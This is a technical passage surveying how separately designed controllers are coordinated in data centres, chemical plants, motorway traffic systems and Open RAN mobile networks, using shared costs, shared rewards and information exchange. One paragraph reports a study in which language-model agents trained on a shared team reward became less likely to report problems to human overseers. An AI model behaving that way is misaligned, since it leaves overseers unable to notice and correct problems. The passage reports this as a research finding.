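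Kephart and colleagues fixed the problem by sending the performance manager one extra number, the true clock frequency. In the example, the estimate would stay at 100 million cycles at any clock speed. On the real server, the oscillations stopped, and performance and power remained stable over a run of the same length.

The conflict was only apparent, since nobody had to change either product's goal to end it. Kephart and colleagues found the real cause by accident and after careful study, though they admit it is unsurprising in hindsight. Anyone watching the processor's load and frequency might have blamed the tension between saving power and serving customers quickly, and spent time adjusting the balance between them. The researchers expected that makers of such products would generally need to work out the smallest set of data the products must share. Sharing data does not solve every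 such problem, since some plant controllers become unstable even though they exchange their plans.

### The trade-off that remained

With the oscillation gone, a real trade-off was left. A lower power cap saves electricity but slows the processor, and beyond some point customers notice. To settle how much delay a watt is worth, Kephart and colleagues combined the two goals in a joint utility:

$$U_{pp}=U(RT)-\varepsilon\times Pwr.$$

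*RT* is the average response time and *Pwr* is the power consumed in watts. *U(RT)* equals 1 when *RT* is within the target of 1000 milliseconds, and falls by 0.1 for every 100 milliseconds beyond it. The administrator chooses ε. At ε = 0.01, saving one watt offsets 10 milliseconds of delay beyond the target, and at ε = 0.05 it offsets 50.

Only the power manager used the joint utility. It received data from the performance manager and chose a cap. The performance manager worked as before, except that it now received the clock frequency. The two never negotiated. The power manager's policy accounted for the performance manager's behaviour because the policy came from measurements that already reflected it.

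The team produced the first such policy by hand. They measured response time and power at 10 cap settings and 11 client counts, then calculated the best cap for each client count. The measurements took about a week for a single blade.

Reinforcement learning needed about 12 hours of data. To collect it, the team randomly raised or lowered the cap by one watt at each step. The probability of a step up was $r/(1+r)$, where *r* is the response time divided by its target, so it was 1/2 when the response time equaled the target and 2/3 when it was twice the target. The system logged the number of clients, the cap and the resulting utility.

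Kephart and colleagues used Sarsa to train a small neural network on this log to forecast the performance part of the utility for each cap. For the power part, they multiplied the cap by −ε, because a second network did only slightly better. The learned policy adds the two forecasts, an approach based on Russell and Zimdars's result, and picks the cap with the largest total. Since the log came from the random walk, the forecasts describe what happens if the random walk also sets the later caps. This matters less because the discount factor was only 0.5.

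The team then ran each policy for about 10 hours on the same varying workload, modelled on traffic to an Olympics website.

| Policy | Average power | Saving | Effect on response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged | 104.9 W | – | Far faster than the target at light load |
| Handcrafted, ε = 0.01 | 95.3 W | 9.2% | Close to the target, exceeding it more often than unmanaged |
| Learned, ε = 0.01 | 96.1 W | 8.4% | Slightly faster than handcrafted |
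| Learned, ε = 0.05 | 92.7 W | 11.6% | Exceeds the target much more often |

Much of the power saving did not reduce performance by the administrator's own standard. At one point in the run, the unmanaged server used about 109 watts and answered in 350 milliseconds, while the handcrafted policy used 97 watts and answered in 900. Both times are within the target, so *U(RT)* is the same. The learned policy with ε = 0.05 let response times run 20–30% over the target to save more power. Almost all the savings came at moderate loads, because the server used little power anyway with few clients and needed full speed with many.

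The experiment shows, on a very small scale, that two separate products can serve a joint goal. Kephart and colleagues had five blades and reported detailed results for one, with a single class of service. One owner controlled everything and could write the joint utility. The coefficient ε works like the weight *k* in the room example. If a hosting company ran the power manager and a tenant ran the performance manager, each would want a different ε, and the method offers no way to choose between them.

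### Turning servers off

The same group moved on to a small cluster in *Autonomic Multi-Agent Management of Power and Performance in Data Centers* (Das, Kephart and colleagues, 2008). One blade distributed requests among three others, and the group wanted to switch blades off when there was little work. The performance agent had to stop sending requests to a blade before the power agent shut it down. A coordination agent acted as an arbiter and told both of them what to do. It followed a table of how many servers to run for each number of clients, which the team had calculated from test measurements and a joint utility.

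Das and colleagues replayed four days of July 1995 traffic to a NASA website at ten times its original speed. The system met its response-time target in 574 of 576 one-minute intervals. It used 20.1% less energy on weekdays and 41.8% less on weekends, or 25.7% less over a full week.

These energy figures are partly calculated. A blade took 5 to 10 minutes to start up, which would have represented up to 100 minutes because the experiment ran at ten times normal speed. The team therefore left all the blades running, stopped sending work to those that were supposed to be off, and counted each of those as using 10 watts.

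The table also had a strange entry. It called for one server below 17 clients, two from 17 and three from 34, but only one above 57. The performance part of this utility ranged from 1000 for fast responses down to a floor of zero for very slow ones. With more than 57 clients on one server, responses would be so slow that the score was close to zero. With three servers, the response time would be near the target, where the score drops sharply with each extra client, so past 57 clients the estimated score no longer made up for the extra electricity. An owner would hardly want to shut down two of three servers just when demand peaked. The replayed traffic never exceeded 55 clients, so this entry was never used. The 2007 utility has no floor and keeps falling as responses get slower.

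### Five controllers at once

*No “Power” Struggles* (Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2008), a study from HP, examines a data centre that runs five kinds of power controller. On each server, an efficiency controller slows the processor when it has little to do, and a server manager slows it when the server exceeds its power cap. A third controller enforces a power cap on a chassis of blade servers, and a fourth enforces one on a group of machines. The fifth moves virtual machines, which are software computers that can share one physical server, onto as few servers as possible and turns off the rest.

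The server manager and the efficiency controller set the same processor speed for different reasons. If the server manager slows a processor to stay within the power cap, the efficiency controller may respond to the processor's heavy load by speeding it up again, until the server overheats. When a power cap limits how much work a server does, the server may also appear to have spare capacity. The controller that moves virtual machines then adds more of them, which makes the overload worse.

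The HP design resolves these clashes by having one controller adjust another's target instead of competing with it for the same setting. The efficiency controller's target is the fraction of time the processor is busy. When the server exceeds its cap, the server manager raises that target, and the efficiency controller responds by slowing the processor. If a server has both its own cap and one from a higher level, the lower cap applies. The controller that moves virtual machines treats the caps as limits on where it can put work, and it corrects each server's load for the processor's current speed. This correction shows that a server that is 100% busy at its lowest speed still has capacity left, which is information IBM's performance manager lacked.

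The team simulated the design with records of 180 servers from nine companies. On a low-power blade model, coordinated controllers reduced performance by 3%, compared with 12% for uncoordinated ones. The uncoordinated controllers saved more power, 72% against 64%, so coordination mainly benefited performance. On a larger server model, coordination cut the performance loss from 19% to 6%, but breaches of the server-level caps rose from 1% to 7%.

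When Raghavendra and colleagues stopped correcting for processor speed, power savings on the blade model fell from 64% to 56%. When they stopped telling the fifth controller about the caps, server-level breaches rose from 5% to 23%. They also ran the first two controllers without coordination on one real server in their laboratory, and it overheated under sustained heavy load. That is only one machine, but it shows that a clash between two controllers can overheat a server as well as waste electricity.

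### Coordination without a common unit

IBM and HP could decide what their controllers shared and what the numbers meant. A cloud provider often cannot, because outside developers write the applications that run on its machines. *Semantic-less Coordination of Power Management and Application Performance* (Kansal, Liu and colleagues, 2009) proposes a scheme, developed at Microsoft, for this situation. Each application publishes one number for the quality of its service, and each power-saving component publishes a number for its current setting. Components receive no information about what the others' numbers mean, or even whether a higher number is better, so they can detect only that a number has changed.

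A lock ensures that only one component acts at a time. A power-saving component takes the lock, lowers its power by one step and checks whether any application's number changes. If a number changes, even for the better, the component returns to its previous setting; otherwise it keeps the saving. Once no component can save more power, the provider can signal that further savings are necessary. An application then takes the lock and lowers its own quality by one step, which may let the power-saving components save more.

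In a test with a single video application on a laptop, the scheme found the best combinations of quality and power. A second test ran a video service and a flight-search service on the same server. Each service had four quality levels, measured in revenue: $4, $3, $2 and $0.50 for video, and $6, $5, $4 and $1 for search. Over 20 runs, the scheme earned less on average for a given amount of energy than a method that could compare the two revenues. Dropping to the lowest level costs the video service $1.50 and the search service $3, but the scheme cannot take this difference into account, so whichever application happens to get the lock first lowers its quality.

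Under this scheme, as under the Nash bargaining solution, an application would gain nothing by multiplying its quality number by ten, since only changes matter. Unlike Nash's rule, the scheme does not guarantee a result on the Pareto frontier, and Kansal and colleagues say it is not optimal. It also depends on every application reducing its quality when asked. An application whose owner ignored the signal could keep its quality while others reduced theirs, at least until the provider enforced limits.

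### Learned controllers for work, cooling and batteries

More recent research gives the separate tasks of a data centre to separate learning agents. Sarkar, Naug and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon Footprint Reduction for Sustainable Data Centers in Real-Time*, trained three of them at Hewlett Packard Enterprise. One postpones flexible computing work to hours when electricity is cleaner, one sets the cooling temperature, and one charges and discharges a battery. Each agent's reward puts a weight of 0.8 on its own goal and 0.1 on each of the other two. The reward for the agent that schedules work is, for example,

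$$0.8\,r_{\text{work}}+0.1\,r_{\text{cooling}}+0.1\,r_{\text{battery}}.$$

The work and battery terms both penalise carbon emissions, and the work term also penalises unfinished work. The cooling term penalises the cost of energy. The effect of a weight of 0.1 therefore depends on the scale of the carbon and money terms, as with the change of units in the room.

The table gives the reduction in emissions over a simulated year, compared with a standard rule-based cooling controller.

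| Location | Work agent alone | Cooling agent alone | Battery agent alone | Sum of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 7.72% | 8.16% | 0.25% | 16.13% | 14.36% |
| New York | 7.13% | 8.02% | 0.41% | 15.56% | 15.08% |
| Washington | 4.27% | 7.54% | 0.46% | 12.27% | 13.96% |

In every location, the three agents together did better than any one of them alone. They saved somewhat less than the sum of their separate savings in Arizona and New York, and more in Washington. Two agents may save the same electricity, so a shortfall does not prove that they conflict. Sarkar and colleagues compared different combinations of agents but not different reward weights, so the results do not show how much the shared 0.1 terms helped. *SustainDC* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated data centres with the same three tasks for comparing methods of training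 such agents.

Whether the agents should learn together may depend on how strongly they affect one another. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated liquid-cooling system, has one set of agents for the cooling towers and another for groups of servers. Joint training was ineffective because the two parts influenced each other only weakly and there were too many possible states, so the agents learned independently. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Carbon-Aware AI Data Centers* (2026), one agent divides incoming jobs among several data centres, and an agent at each site decides when to run them. Letting the first agent keep changing this division, rather than fixing it, lowered both carbon emissions and the number of dropped jobs. *DCcluster-Opt* (2025) lists as an open question how a battery controller should work with a scheduler that places jobs across several sites.

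Missing information is also a concern. Cooling systems usually respond only after a temperature sensor registers a rise, although the job scheduler already has information about what is about to run. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (Sunkara, 2026) simulates six racks of servers in which the scheduler sends the cooling controller each job's type and start time. Racks spent 19.5% of the time above the temperature limit, down from 44.7%, while a measure of pumping effort rose by 25.4%.

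Sunkara attributes the improvement mainly to advance notice, but about three-quarters of the improvement remained without any notice, when the figure was 25.5%. In one trial, the new controller also kept the racks at an average of 48.5 °C, below the target of 62 °C. Some of the benefit may therefore come from cooling the racks more rather than cooling them earlier.

Other researchers have returned to the single controller that the IBM team considered impractical. *DataCenterGym* (2026) and *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) both plan computing and cooling within one layered system. Zhou and Cavraro (2026), in *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets*, use a single optimisation to choose processor power caps and the timing and location of jobs. In a year-long simulation with Californian electricity prices, this cut energy costs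 by 6.3% for the same amount of work. Such a planner has no second controller to clash with, but it needs one operator with authority over every site and setting. Planning everything together is also still unusual. *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026) found few earlier designs that coordinate flexible computing work with several on-site energy sources from the day-ahead schedule down to minute-by-minute control.

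## Plant controllers with their own costs and with a shared cost

A chemical plant, like a data centre, can have one central controller or a separate controller for each part. Sending the performance manager one extra number stopped the oscillation on the IBM server, but plant controllers can make the plant unstable even when they exchange their entire plans. Whether this happens depends on how strongly the parts affect one another and on whether each controller minimises its own cost or a shared cost.

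### One controller per unit

Many plants use model predictive control, in which a controller plans using a mathematical model of the process it runs. At regular intervals it measures the current state, finds the sequence of settings with the lowest predicted cost over the next *N* steps, and applies only the first setting. Measuring and planning again at each interval lets it correct for errors in the model. The cost usually penalises squared deviations from a target and squared control effort, like the rewards in the room example with the sign reversed. The plan must stay within hard limits, such as the largest flow a valve allows.

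A plant consists of connected units, such as reactors and separators. Recycling material and reusing heat saves money, but it also means that a change in one unit disturbs the others. Most standard implementations still give each unit its own controller, according to *Distributed Model Predictive Control* (Venkat, 2006). A central controller could account for all the connections, and faster computers have made that more practical. *Cooperative distributed model predictive control* (Stewart, Venkat and colleagues, 2010) explains that the objections are often organisational, because every unit would depend on one controller that is hard to coordinate and maintain. Parts of the system may also belong to different organisations that cannot practically share everything a central controller needs to know.

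Without a central controller, engineers have three main options. In decentralised control, each controller treats the effects of the other units as outside disturbances. In noncooperative control, the controllers exchange their planned settings, and each revises its own plan to minimise the cost of its own unit. In cooperative control, they also exchange plans, but each minimises the same weighted sum of the units' costs. For two units this is

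$$V=\rho_1V_1+\rho_2V_2,$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the units' costs and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are positive weights. Each controller still changes only its own settings.

### Compatible goals and plans that run away

Exchanging plans can fail even when the goals are fully compatible. Suppose controller 1 sets $u_1$, controller 2 sets $u_2$, and their costs are

$$V_1=(u_1+2u_2-1)^2,\qquad V_2=(u_1+u_2-1)^2.$$

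Both costs are zero at $u_1=1$ and $u_2=0$, so the controllers have nothing to bargain over. They take turns, and each knows the other's current setting. When each minimises its own cost, controller 1 chooses $u_1=1-2u_2$ and controller 2 chooses $u_2=1-u_1$. When both minimise the sum $V_1+V_2$, controller 1 chooses $u_1=1-1.5u_2$ and controller 2 chooses $u_2=0.6(1-u_1)$. Both schemes in the table start from $u_2=1$.

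| Round | Own costs: u₁ | u₂ | V₁ + V₂ | Shared cost: u₁ | u₂ | V₁ + V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −3 | 4 | 16 | −0.35 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 3 | −7 | 8 | 64 | −0.215 | 0.729 | 0.30 |

When each controller minimizes its own cost, every update brings that controller's cost to zero but leaves the other's cost higher than it was before the other's last update. The error doubles each round until a valve reaches its limit. With the shared cost, $u_2$ always moves in the right direction, but it shrinks by only 10% a round and takes 44 rounds to fall below 0.01.

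The two systems in the room reached an equilibrium that was bad for both. In this example, the only Nash equilibrium is the perfect solution, and the controllers with their own costs move away from it.

This happens because controller 1's cost depends twice as strongly on $u_2$ as on $u_1$, yet controller 1 can adjust only $u_1$. If the controllers swapped inputs, the own-cost scheme would halve $u_2$ every round and reach the solution much faster than the shared-cost scheme does. Own costs can therefore work well, but someone has to check first that the units' effects on one another are weak enough.

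### Why stopping early is safe with a shared cost

When each plant controller minimizes its own cost, there is no general guarantee that the controllers will converge, as Pannocchia (2019) notes in *Distributed Model Predictive Control*. If they do converge, they reach a Nash equilibrium, but nobody has proved that the resulting settings keep the plant stable.

*Stability and optimality of distributed model predictive control* (Venkat, Rawlings and Wright, 2005) gives two examples in which controllers did worse with their own costs than with a shared cost. In the first, a problem with a single decision and two quadratic costs, own-cost updates led to an equilibrium off the Pareto frontier, while shared-cost updates reached the frontier after seven rounds. The second was a simulated plant with seven inputs and seven outputs, divided between two controllers. The own-cost controllers had not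 converged after 100 rounds of exchanging plans, and applying the plans they had by then made the plant unstable. With a shared cost, one round was enough to stabilise the plant, and its performance was comparable to that of a central controller.

A real controller may have to act before the exchange of plans has converged, because the next interval is about to begin. If the controllers share a cost, they can stop the exchange at any point.

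The first is that no round of exchanges raises the plant-wide cost. Each controller finds its best plan given the others' latest plans, then moves only part of the way towards it. With two controllers and equal step weights, each moves halfway, so the new joint plan is the average of the two plans that would result if each controller made its full move alone. Neither of those plans has a higher plant-wide cost than the current one. Because the cost function is convex, or bowl-shaped, the cost of their average is no higher than the average of their costs.

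Second, the controllers start each new interval from the previous plan, removing the step they have just carried out and adding a step with zero input at the end. Suppose the old plan had a predicted cost of 100, of which the first step accounted for 10. The new starting plan has a predicted cost of 90, because the original figure already included a final term for everything after the last planned step. Further exchanges can only lower it. The predicted cost therefore keeps falling until the plant reaches its target, however few exchanges the controllers have time for. This reasoning fails when each controller has its own cost, because a move that lowers one unit's cost can raise the total.

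The proof by Stewart and colleagues assumes that the plant follows a linear model and that the cost penalises the use of every input. If the plant has unstable modes, meaning patterns of deviation that do not die out by themselves, the controllers' inputs must be able to stabilise them, the cost must reflect them, and the horizon *N* must be long enough for the plan to bring them to zero by its last step. The proof sets no limit on how strongly the units interact.

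Controllers that minimise the same plant-wide cost can still get stuck when they share a limited resource. Suppose two units have 10 tonnes of steam between them and use 5 each, although a split of 6 and 4 would lower the plant-wide cost. The first controller can't take more steam while the second is using 5, and the second won't use less because that change alone would raise the cost. The plant remains stable, but it may never reach the best plan. Stewart and colleagues solve this by letting both controllers propose values for all the inputs that the shared limit affects.

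### Two reactors and a separator

Stewart and colleagues tested the arrangements on a simulated plant with two reactors and a separator. The reactors convert a raw material into the product, some of which turns into an unwanted by-product. The separator sends most of its vapour output back to the first reactor. This recycle flow is 66.2 kilograms per second, about eight times the first reactor's fresh feed, so the units affect each other strongly. They changed the target for the product's concentration in the separator and added up the cost of the plant's response.

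| Arrangement | Cost | Above central control |
|---|---|---|
| Central controller | 1.76 | – |
| Shared cost, 10 rounds of exchange | 1.94 | 10% |
| Shared cost, 1 round | 3.12 | 77% |
| Own costs, plans exchanged | 4.69 | 166% |
| Own costs, no exchange | 185 | about 10,400% |

Missing information caused most of the loss, as it had on IBM's server. Exchanging plans cut the cost from 185 to 4.69 without changing any controller's goal. Giving the controllers a shared cost to minimize then lowered it to 1.94.

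The controllers' cost functions probably explain much of that second improvement. The two reactors' cost functions mainly cover each reactor's liquid level and temperature. Only the separator's cost function gives a large weight, 1,000, to the product's concentration. A reactor controller could therefore hardly lower its own cost by adjusting its feed or heat to help the separator meet the new target.

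The result comes from one change of target in one linearised model, and the order of the last two rows can differ in other cases. Stewart and colleagues point out that, when units interact strongly, own-cost controllers that exchange plans may do worse than controllers that exchange nothing. *Distributed MPC Strategies With Application to Power System Automatic Generation Control* (Venkat, Hiskens and colleagues, 2008) applies the shared-cost method to electricity generation, where it matches central control if the controllers have time to converge.

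### One reward for a whole motorway

Learning systems can also share a cost if their designer gives them all the same reward. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments*, did this in a simulation of an 18-kilometre urban expressway in Changchun, China. Nine gantries display speed limits for individual lanes, and three ramp meters use traffic lights to control how many vehicles join the road. Holding vehicles on a ramp keeps the main road moving, but the queue may spill back into city streets. Lower speed limits upstream can open gaps for joining traffic, but they delay the drivers who have to slow down.

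The design has two layers. A central model predictive controller sets all the speed limits and ramp meters every 10 minutes, based on predictions for the next 30 minutes. Learned controllers adjust these settings every two minutes using local measurements. Fixed bounds keep each speed limit between 40 and 80 km/h and allow it to change by at most 20 km/h at a time.

Every learned controller receives the same reward, which combines collision risk, speed on the main road, queues on the ramps and smoothness of the commands. The first three terms are weighted 1:5:0.2. Ma and colleagues chose the weights through preliminary experiments, partly to bring terms with different units onto a similar scale and partly to balance safety against efficiency. Because the weights serve both purposes, the 0.2 on ramp queues does not by itself show how much a driver's time on the ramp counts compared with time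 on the main road.

The simulation used traffic volumes recorded over 13 hours in November 2022. Ma and colleagues report that their system learned faster than several other predictive and learning controllers and outperformed them on various measures. It also handled random variation in traffic demand much better than learning alone did.

These comparisons measure the whole two-layer design, so they do not isolate the effect of the shared reward. Ma and colleagues chose a shared reward to prevent "destructive, self-interested local games" between the controllers, but they mention no version with individual rewards in their summary of the results. The study is evidence that a shared reward can work on a road with a single operator, but it does not show whether the controllers would have worked against each other without one.

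### What a shared reward costs

When all the controllers receive the same reward, one that acts well gets no more than one that makes a mistake. Working out which controller deserves the credit is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the group grows. Suppose a better action by one controller adds 1 to the shared reward, while 16 other controllers are experimenting and each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The combined noise has a standard deviation of 4, so the controller has to try an action 64 times before the standard error of its average reward falls to 0.5, half the size of the effect. With a separate reward that excluded the others' noise, the difference could be obvious after one attempt.

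Evidence on how serious this is in practice is mixed. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents and rewarded everything the agents wrote according to the group's overall result. The average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps, without any estimate of individual contributions. They also cite earlier experiments in which training only on a team reward matched methods designed to assign credit. However, the developers of the language model Kimi K2.5 trained only the agent that distributes the work, because they were concerned about unclear credit and unstable training. The agents in *Avalon-M1* also have an advantage that separately trained controllers lack, because they share one underlying model and whatever training teaches one agent reaches the others.

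When agents share a reward, anything the designer leaves out of it is missing for all of them. Zarov and colleagues found that, during training, their agents continued to refuse almost all harmful actions but became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three test scenarios. They suspect this happened because the training never rewarded such reports, though their experiments do not isolate the cause.

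The controllers must also agree on the weights. In the small example above, any positive weights lead to the solution if both controllers use the same ones. If each controller counts its own cost ten times as heavily as the other's, $u_2$ grows by about 64% a round. Even if only controller 2 goes back to its own cost while controller 1 minimises the sum, $u_2$ grows by 50% a round.

Venkat and colleagues consider the shared cost an attractive option for plants with several owners. But each owner would have to accept the weights and trust the others to keep using them, because the stability proof covers only controllers that all minimise the same weighted total.

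Even when every controller keeps to the weights, lowering the total cost can raise the cost of an individual unit. In the first round of the shared-cost scheme, controller 2 reduces $u_2$ from 1 to 0.9, which raises its own cost from 0.25 to 0.36 and lowers controller 1's cost from 0.25 to 0.09. The increase is temporary here, because both costs eventually reach zero. If no plan is best for every unit, one unit may be permanently worse off, and a separate owner of that unit would want compensation.

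### Combining individual and shared rewards

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) proposes FCGrad, a method in which each agent learns from both individual and shared rewards. This might help in Cleanup, one of the paper's test games, where agents earn rewards by collecting apples, but apples grow back only if an agent clears away waste. If every agent trains only on the group's average reward, some may end up clearing waste all the time and collecting no apples.

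An agent of this kind learns by making small changes to the numbers that define its policy. The gradient is the direction of change that increases a return fastest. Each agent calculates one gradient for its individual return, $g_{\text{ind}}$, and one for the average return of the group, $g_{\text{col}}$. The two conflict if they point more than 90 degrees apart, that is, if

$$g_{\text{ind}}\cdot g_{\text{col}}<0.$$

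If there is no conflict, the agent follows a weighted sum of the two gradients. If there is a conflict and the agent's return is no higher than the group average, it follows its individual gradient with the part that opposes the group removed:

$$\tilde g_{\text{ind}}=g_{\text{ind}}-\frac{g_{\text{ind}}\cdot g_{\text{col}}}{\lVert g_{\text{col}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{col}}.$$

If the agent's return is above the average, it instead follows the group's gradient, after removing the part that would lower its own return.

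For a policy with two parameters, the individual gradient $g_{\text{ind}}=(2,0)$ and the group gradient $g_{\text{col}}=(-1,1)$ conflict because their dot product is −2. An agent below the average moves in the direction (1, 1), which is at right angles to the group gradient and raises the agent's own return. An agent above the average moves in the direction (0, 1), which is at right angles to its individual gradient and raises the group's return.

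Kim and Sycara argue that, for smooth objectives and small enough steps, neither the agent's own return nor the group's average falls. This holds only to first order. If the objective is curved, a step at right angles to the gradient can still lower the return slightly, by an amount proportional to the square of the step size. The argument also leaves out that one agent's step may lower another agent's individual return even if the average does not fall.

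A second theorem gives conditions under which each agent's return converges to the group average, so that all agents end up with equal returns. The step sizes must shrink in a particular way, and new conflicts between the two gradients must keep arising as long as the returns differ. Kim and Sycara think the second condition is reasonable where individual and group interests diverge, but whether it holds depends on the task, and the method cannot ensure it.

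The researchers tested FCGrad on Cleanup, Harvest and a coin game in which one colour of coin appears more often than the other. In Harvest, agents that pick apples too greedily leave less for everyone later. In Cleanup and Harvest, the researchers also started some agents closer to the waste or the apples. They report that FCGrad achieved higher social welfare than the methods they compared it with, while the agents' individual rewards remained fair. The agents had to share their rewards with each other to calculate the group average.

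Like the plain sum in the room example, FCGrad is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If one agent's designer multiplied its reward by ten, the agent would appear well above the average and would follow the group's gradient in every conflict, even if it was doing badly.

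## Control programs from different vendors in a mobile network

Controllers can all be given the same reward only if someone is able to set every controller's reward. A mobile operator that buys ready-made control programs usually can't do this. Although the operator owns the network and every program acts on its behalf, each vendor has already decided what its own program maximises.

### Several programs on one base station

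A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio, through base stations that each serve one or more areas called cells. Operators traditionally bought all of it from one vendor. Open RAN is a design that divides it into components with standard interfaces, so operators can combine equipment and software from several vendors. An industry body, the O-RAN Alliance, writes the specifications.

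In this design, a controller outside the base stations runs programs called xApps. Each xApp receives measurements, such as data rates and the amount of data waiting to be sent. It then sends back settings, such as a cell's transmit power or a user group's share of radio capacity. This loop takes between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. Another controller runs slower programs, called rApps, which set longer-term policies.

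Many xApps are policies trained by reinforcement learning. The specifications require offline training and validation before an xApp runs on a live network. Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) point out in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* that conflicts can still occur, because some arise only under conditions that change during operation. Corici, Modroiu and colleagues (2024) wrote that developers had until then built and validated each xApp in isolation, and that commercial use would require comprehensive conflict mitigation.

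### Direct, indirect and implicit conflict

A direct conflict occurs when two xApps try to control the same setting. For example, one assigns a phone to cell A while the other assigns it to cell B. The controller can detect this by comparing the two commands before either takes effect.

In an indirect conflict, the xApps change different settings that affect the same outcome. *XAI4C* (Varshney, Puligheddu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one xApp that tilts an antenna to improve coverage while another adjusts the rules for handovers, in which the network passes a phone from one cell to the next. Both changes shift the border between the cells.

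An implicit conflict arises when xApps with different goals degrade the network's performance even though their settings have no obvious connection. For example, one xApp might switch off a quiet base station at night to save electricity, and an hour later another xApp, which protects emergency calls in the next district, might start missing its target. The operator sees only that a measurement has worsened, which a passing crowd or bad weather could also explain.

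The best-known case in mobile networks is a phone that two cells keep passing back and forth. Suppose cell A's signal at the phone is *d* decibels stronger than cell B's. To relieve cell A, a load-balancing xApp adds a bonus of *b* decibels to cell B's signal when the network decides whether to move a phone from A to B, but not when it decides whether to move one back. A second xApp sets a margin *h*, the lead that a new cell needs before the phone switches. The phone moves from A to B if $b-d>h$, and from B to A if $d>h$. It goes back and forth if both are true:

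$$h<d<b-h.$$

Such a *d* exists only if *b* is greater than 2*h*. With a bonus of 5 and a margin of 3, no phone is affected. The second xApp then lowers the margin to 1 so that fast-moving phones switch before they lose their signal. The lower margin would be harmless without the bonus, but with it, every phone for which *d* lies between 1 and 4 keeps switching between B and A.

Varshney and colleagues cite earlier work on an urban network in which this ping-pong effect could cause many failed handovers when xApps for load balancing and for reliable handovers ran without coordination. The conflict in this example is indirect and mostly not a real one, because a rule that keeps *b* at or below 2*h* would stop the ping-pong and let both xApps keep pursuing their goals within that limit. But someone has to know the rule, and each vendor may know only about its own setting.

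Researchers disagree about how well an operator can anticipate conflicts between xApps. Erdol, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *xApp Distillation*, treat indirect conflicts as almost impossible to detect before the xApps act. That seems too strong for cases like the one above, where an engineer who knew the handover formula could have predicted the conflict. Varshney and colleagues list several ways to anticipate conflicts, such as checking which settings each xApp will control. They also describe PACIFISTA, a framework that runs xApps in a test environment, builds statistical profiles of their behaviour and predicts how severe their conflicts will be. Its predictions depend on the quality and detail of the data. *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (2025) objects that existing methods assume all conflicts are known in advance, which is not always true. An operator may have no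 evidence of an implicit conflict until performance drops.

Conflicts can also arise between programs on the two controllers. An rApp may set a policy to save energy over the day while an xApp acts to cut delays over the next second.

### One reward, three groups of users

The vendor's choice of reward can matter even when only one xApp is running. Tsampazi, D'Oro and colleagues trained and compared 23 xApps in *PandORA*. These xApps divide a base station's capacity among three groups of users, called slices. One slice is for video and other fast downloads, one is for short messages from large numbers of sensors, and one is for urgent traffic such as messages between vehicles. Each slice had two devices.

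The team ran the xApps on Colosseum, an emulator in which real radios and base-station software communicate through artificial radio conditions. The reward at each step is

$$w_1\times\text{video rate}+w_2\times\text{sensor packets}-w_3\times\text{urgent data waiting},$$

with the video rate in megabits per second (Mbps) and the waiting data in bytes. Some xApps control the share of capacity that each slice gets. Others control scheduling, which is the rule for taking turns within a slice, and some control both. The table shows median results for five of them. The median amount of urgent data waiting was zero for all five, so the competition was between video and sensors.

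| What the xApp controls | Discount factor | Sensor weight | Video rate | Sensor packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.99 | 0.23 | 3.64 Mbps | 37 |
| Shares | 0.5 | 0.23 | 4.11 Mbps | 26 |
| Shares and scheduling | 0.5 | 0.23 | 4.17 Mbps | 16 |
| Shares and scheduling | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.21 Mbps | 21 |
| Scheduling | 0.99 | 0.23 | 2.13 Mbps | 25 |

The first two xApps differ only in their discount factor. The one that gives more weight to future rewards delivered 42% more sensor packets and 12% less video. An operator choosing between them would be deciding whether to favor its sensor customers or its video customers, probably without knowing it, because a discount factor looks like a technical setting.

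The reward's weights do not explain the shift. The video weight is about 72, so one extra Mbps counts as much as 314 extra sensor packets. Compared with the second xApp, the first loses 0.48 Mbps, equivalent to about 150 packets, and gains 11 packets. By these medians, the far-sighted xApp did worse on the reward it was trained to maximise. The medians are only a rough guide to the average reward, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that training didn't find the best policy for that discount factor. The operator could have learned little from the reward function about which slice would benefit.

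The third and fourth xApps show the effect of changing a weight. Tsampazi and colleagues divided each measurement by the highest value in their records, 13.88 Mbps for video and 304 packets for sensors, then applied priorities of 1,000 and 456. The sensor weight is therefore 456/304 = 1.5. This keeps the choice of units separate from the choice of priorities, which was not done for the temperature controllers in the room example.

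Raising the sensor weight more than sixfold increased the number of sensor packets from 16 to 21, and video speed also rose slightly. The earlier policy was therefore not on the Pareto frontier, and a conflict with video explains at most part of its poor service to sensors.

Old data had a similar effect. When the base station sent measurements to the third xApp in the table every 250 milliseconds instead of once a second, sensor packets rose from 16 to 25 and video fell only from 4.17 to 4.14 Mbps. As on the IBM server, part of the apparent trade-off came from a controller acting on outdated measurements. The scheduling xApp was even more sensitive to timing. Shortening the interval for its reports and commands from 250 to 100 milliseconds raised its video rate from 2.02 to 4.03 Mbps and reduced sensor packets by two.

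Tsampazi and colleagues also ran four xApps side by side. One divided the capacity, and each of the others chose the scheduling rule for one slice. With schedulers trained by one learning method at a discount factor of 0.5, the medians were 4.02 Mbps of video and 17 sensor packets. With schedulers trained by another method at 0.95, they were about 3.78 Mbps and 27 packets. The xApp that divided the capacity was the same in both cases, so replacing a vendor's schedulers could change each slice's performance without anyone adjusting the shares.

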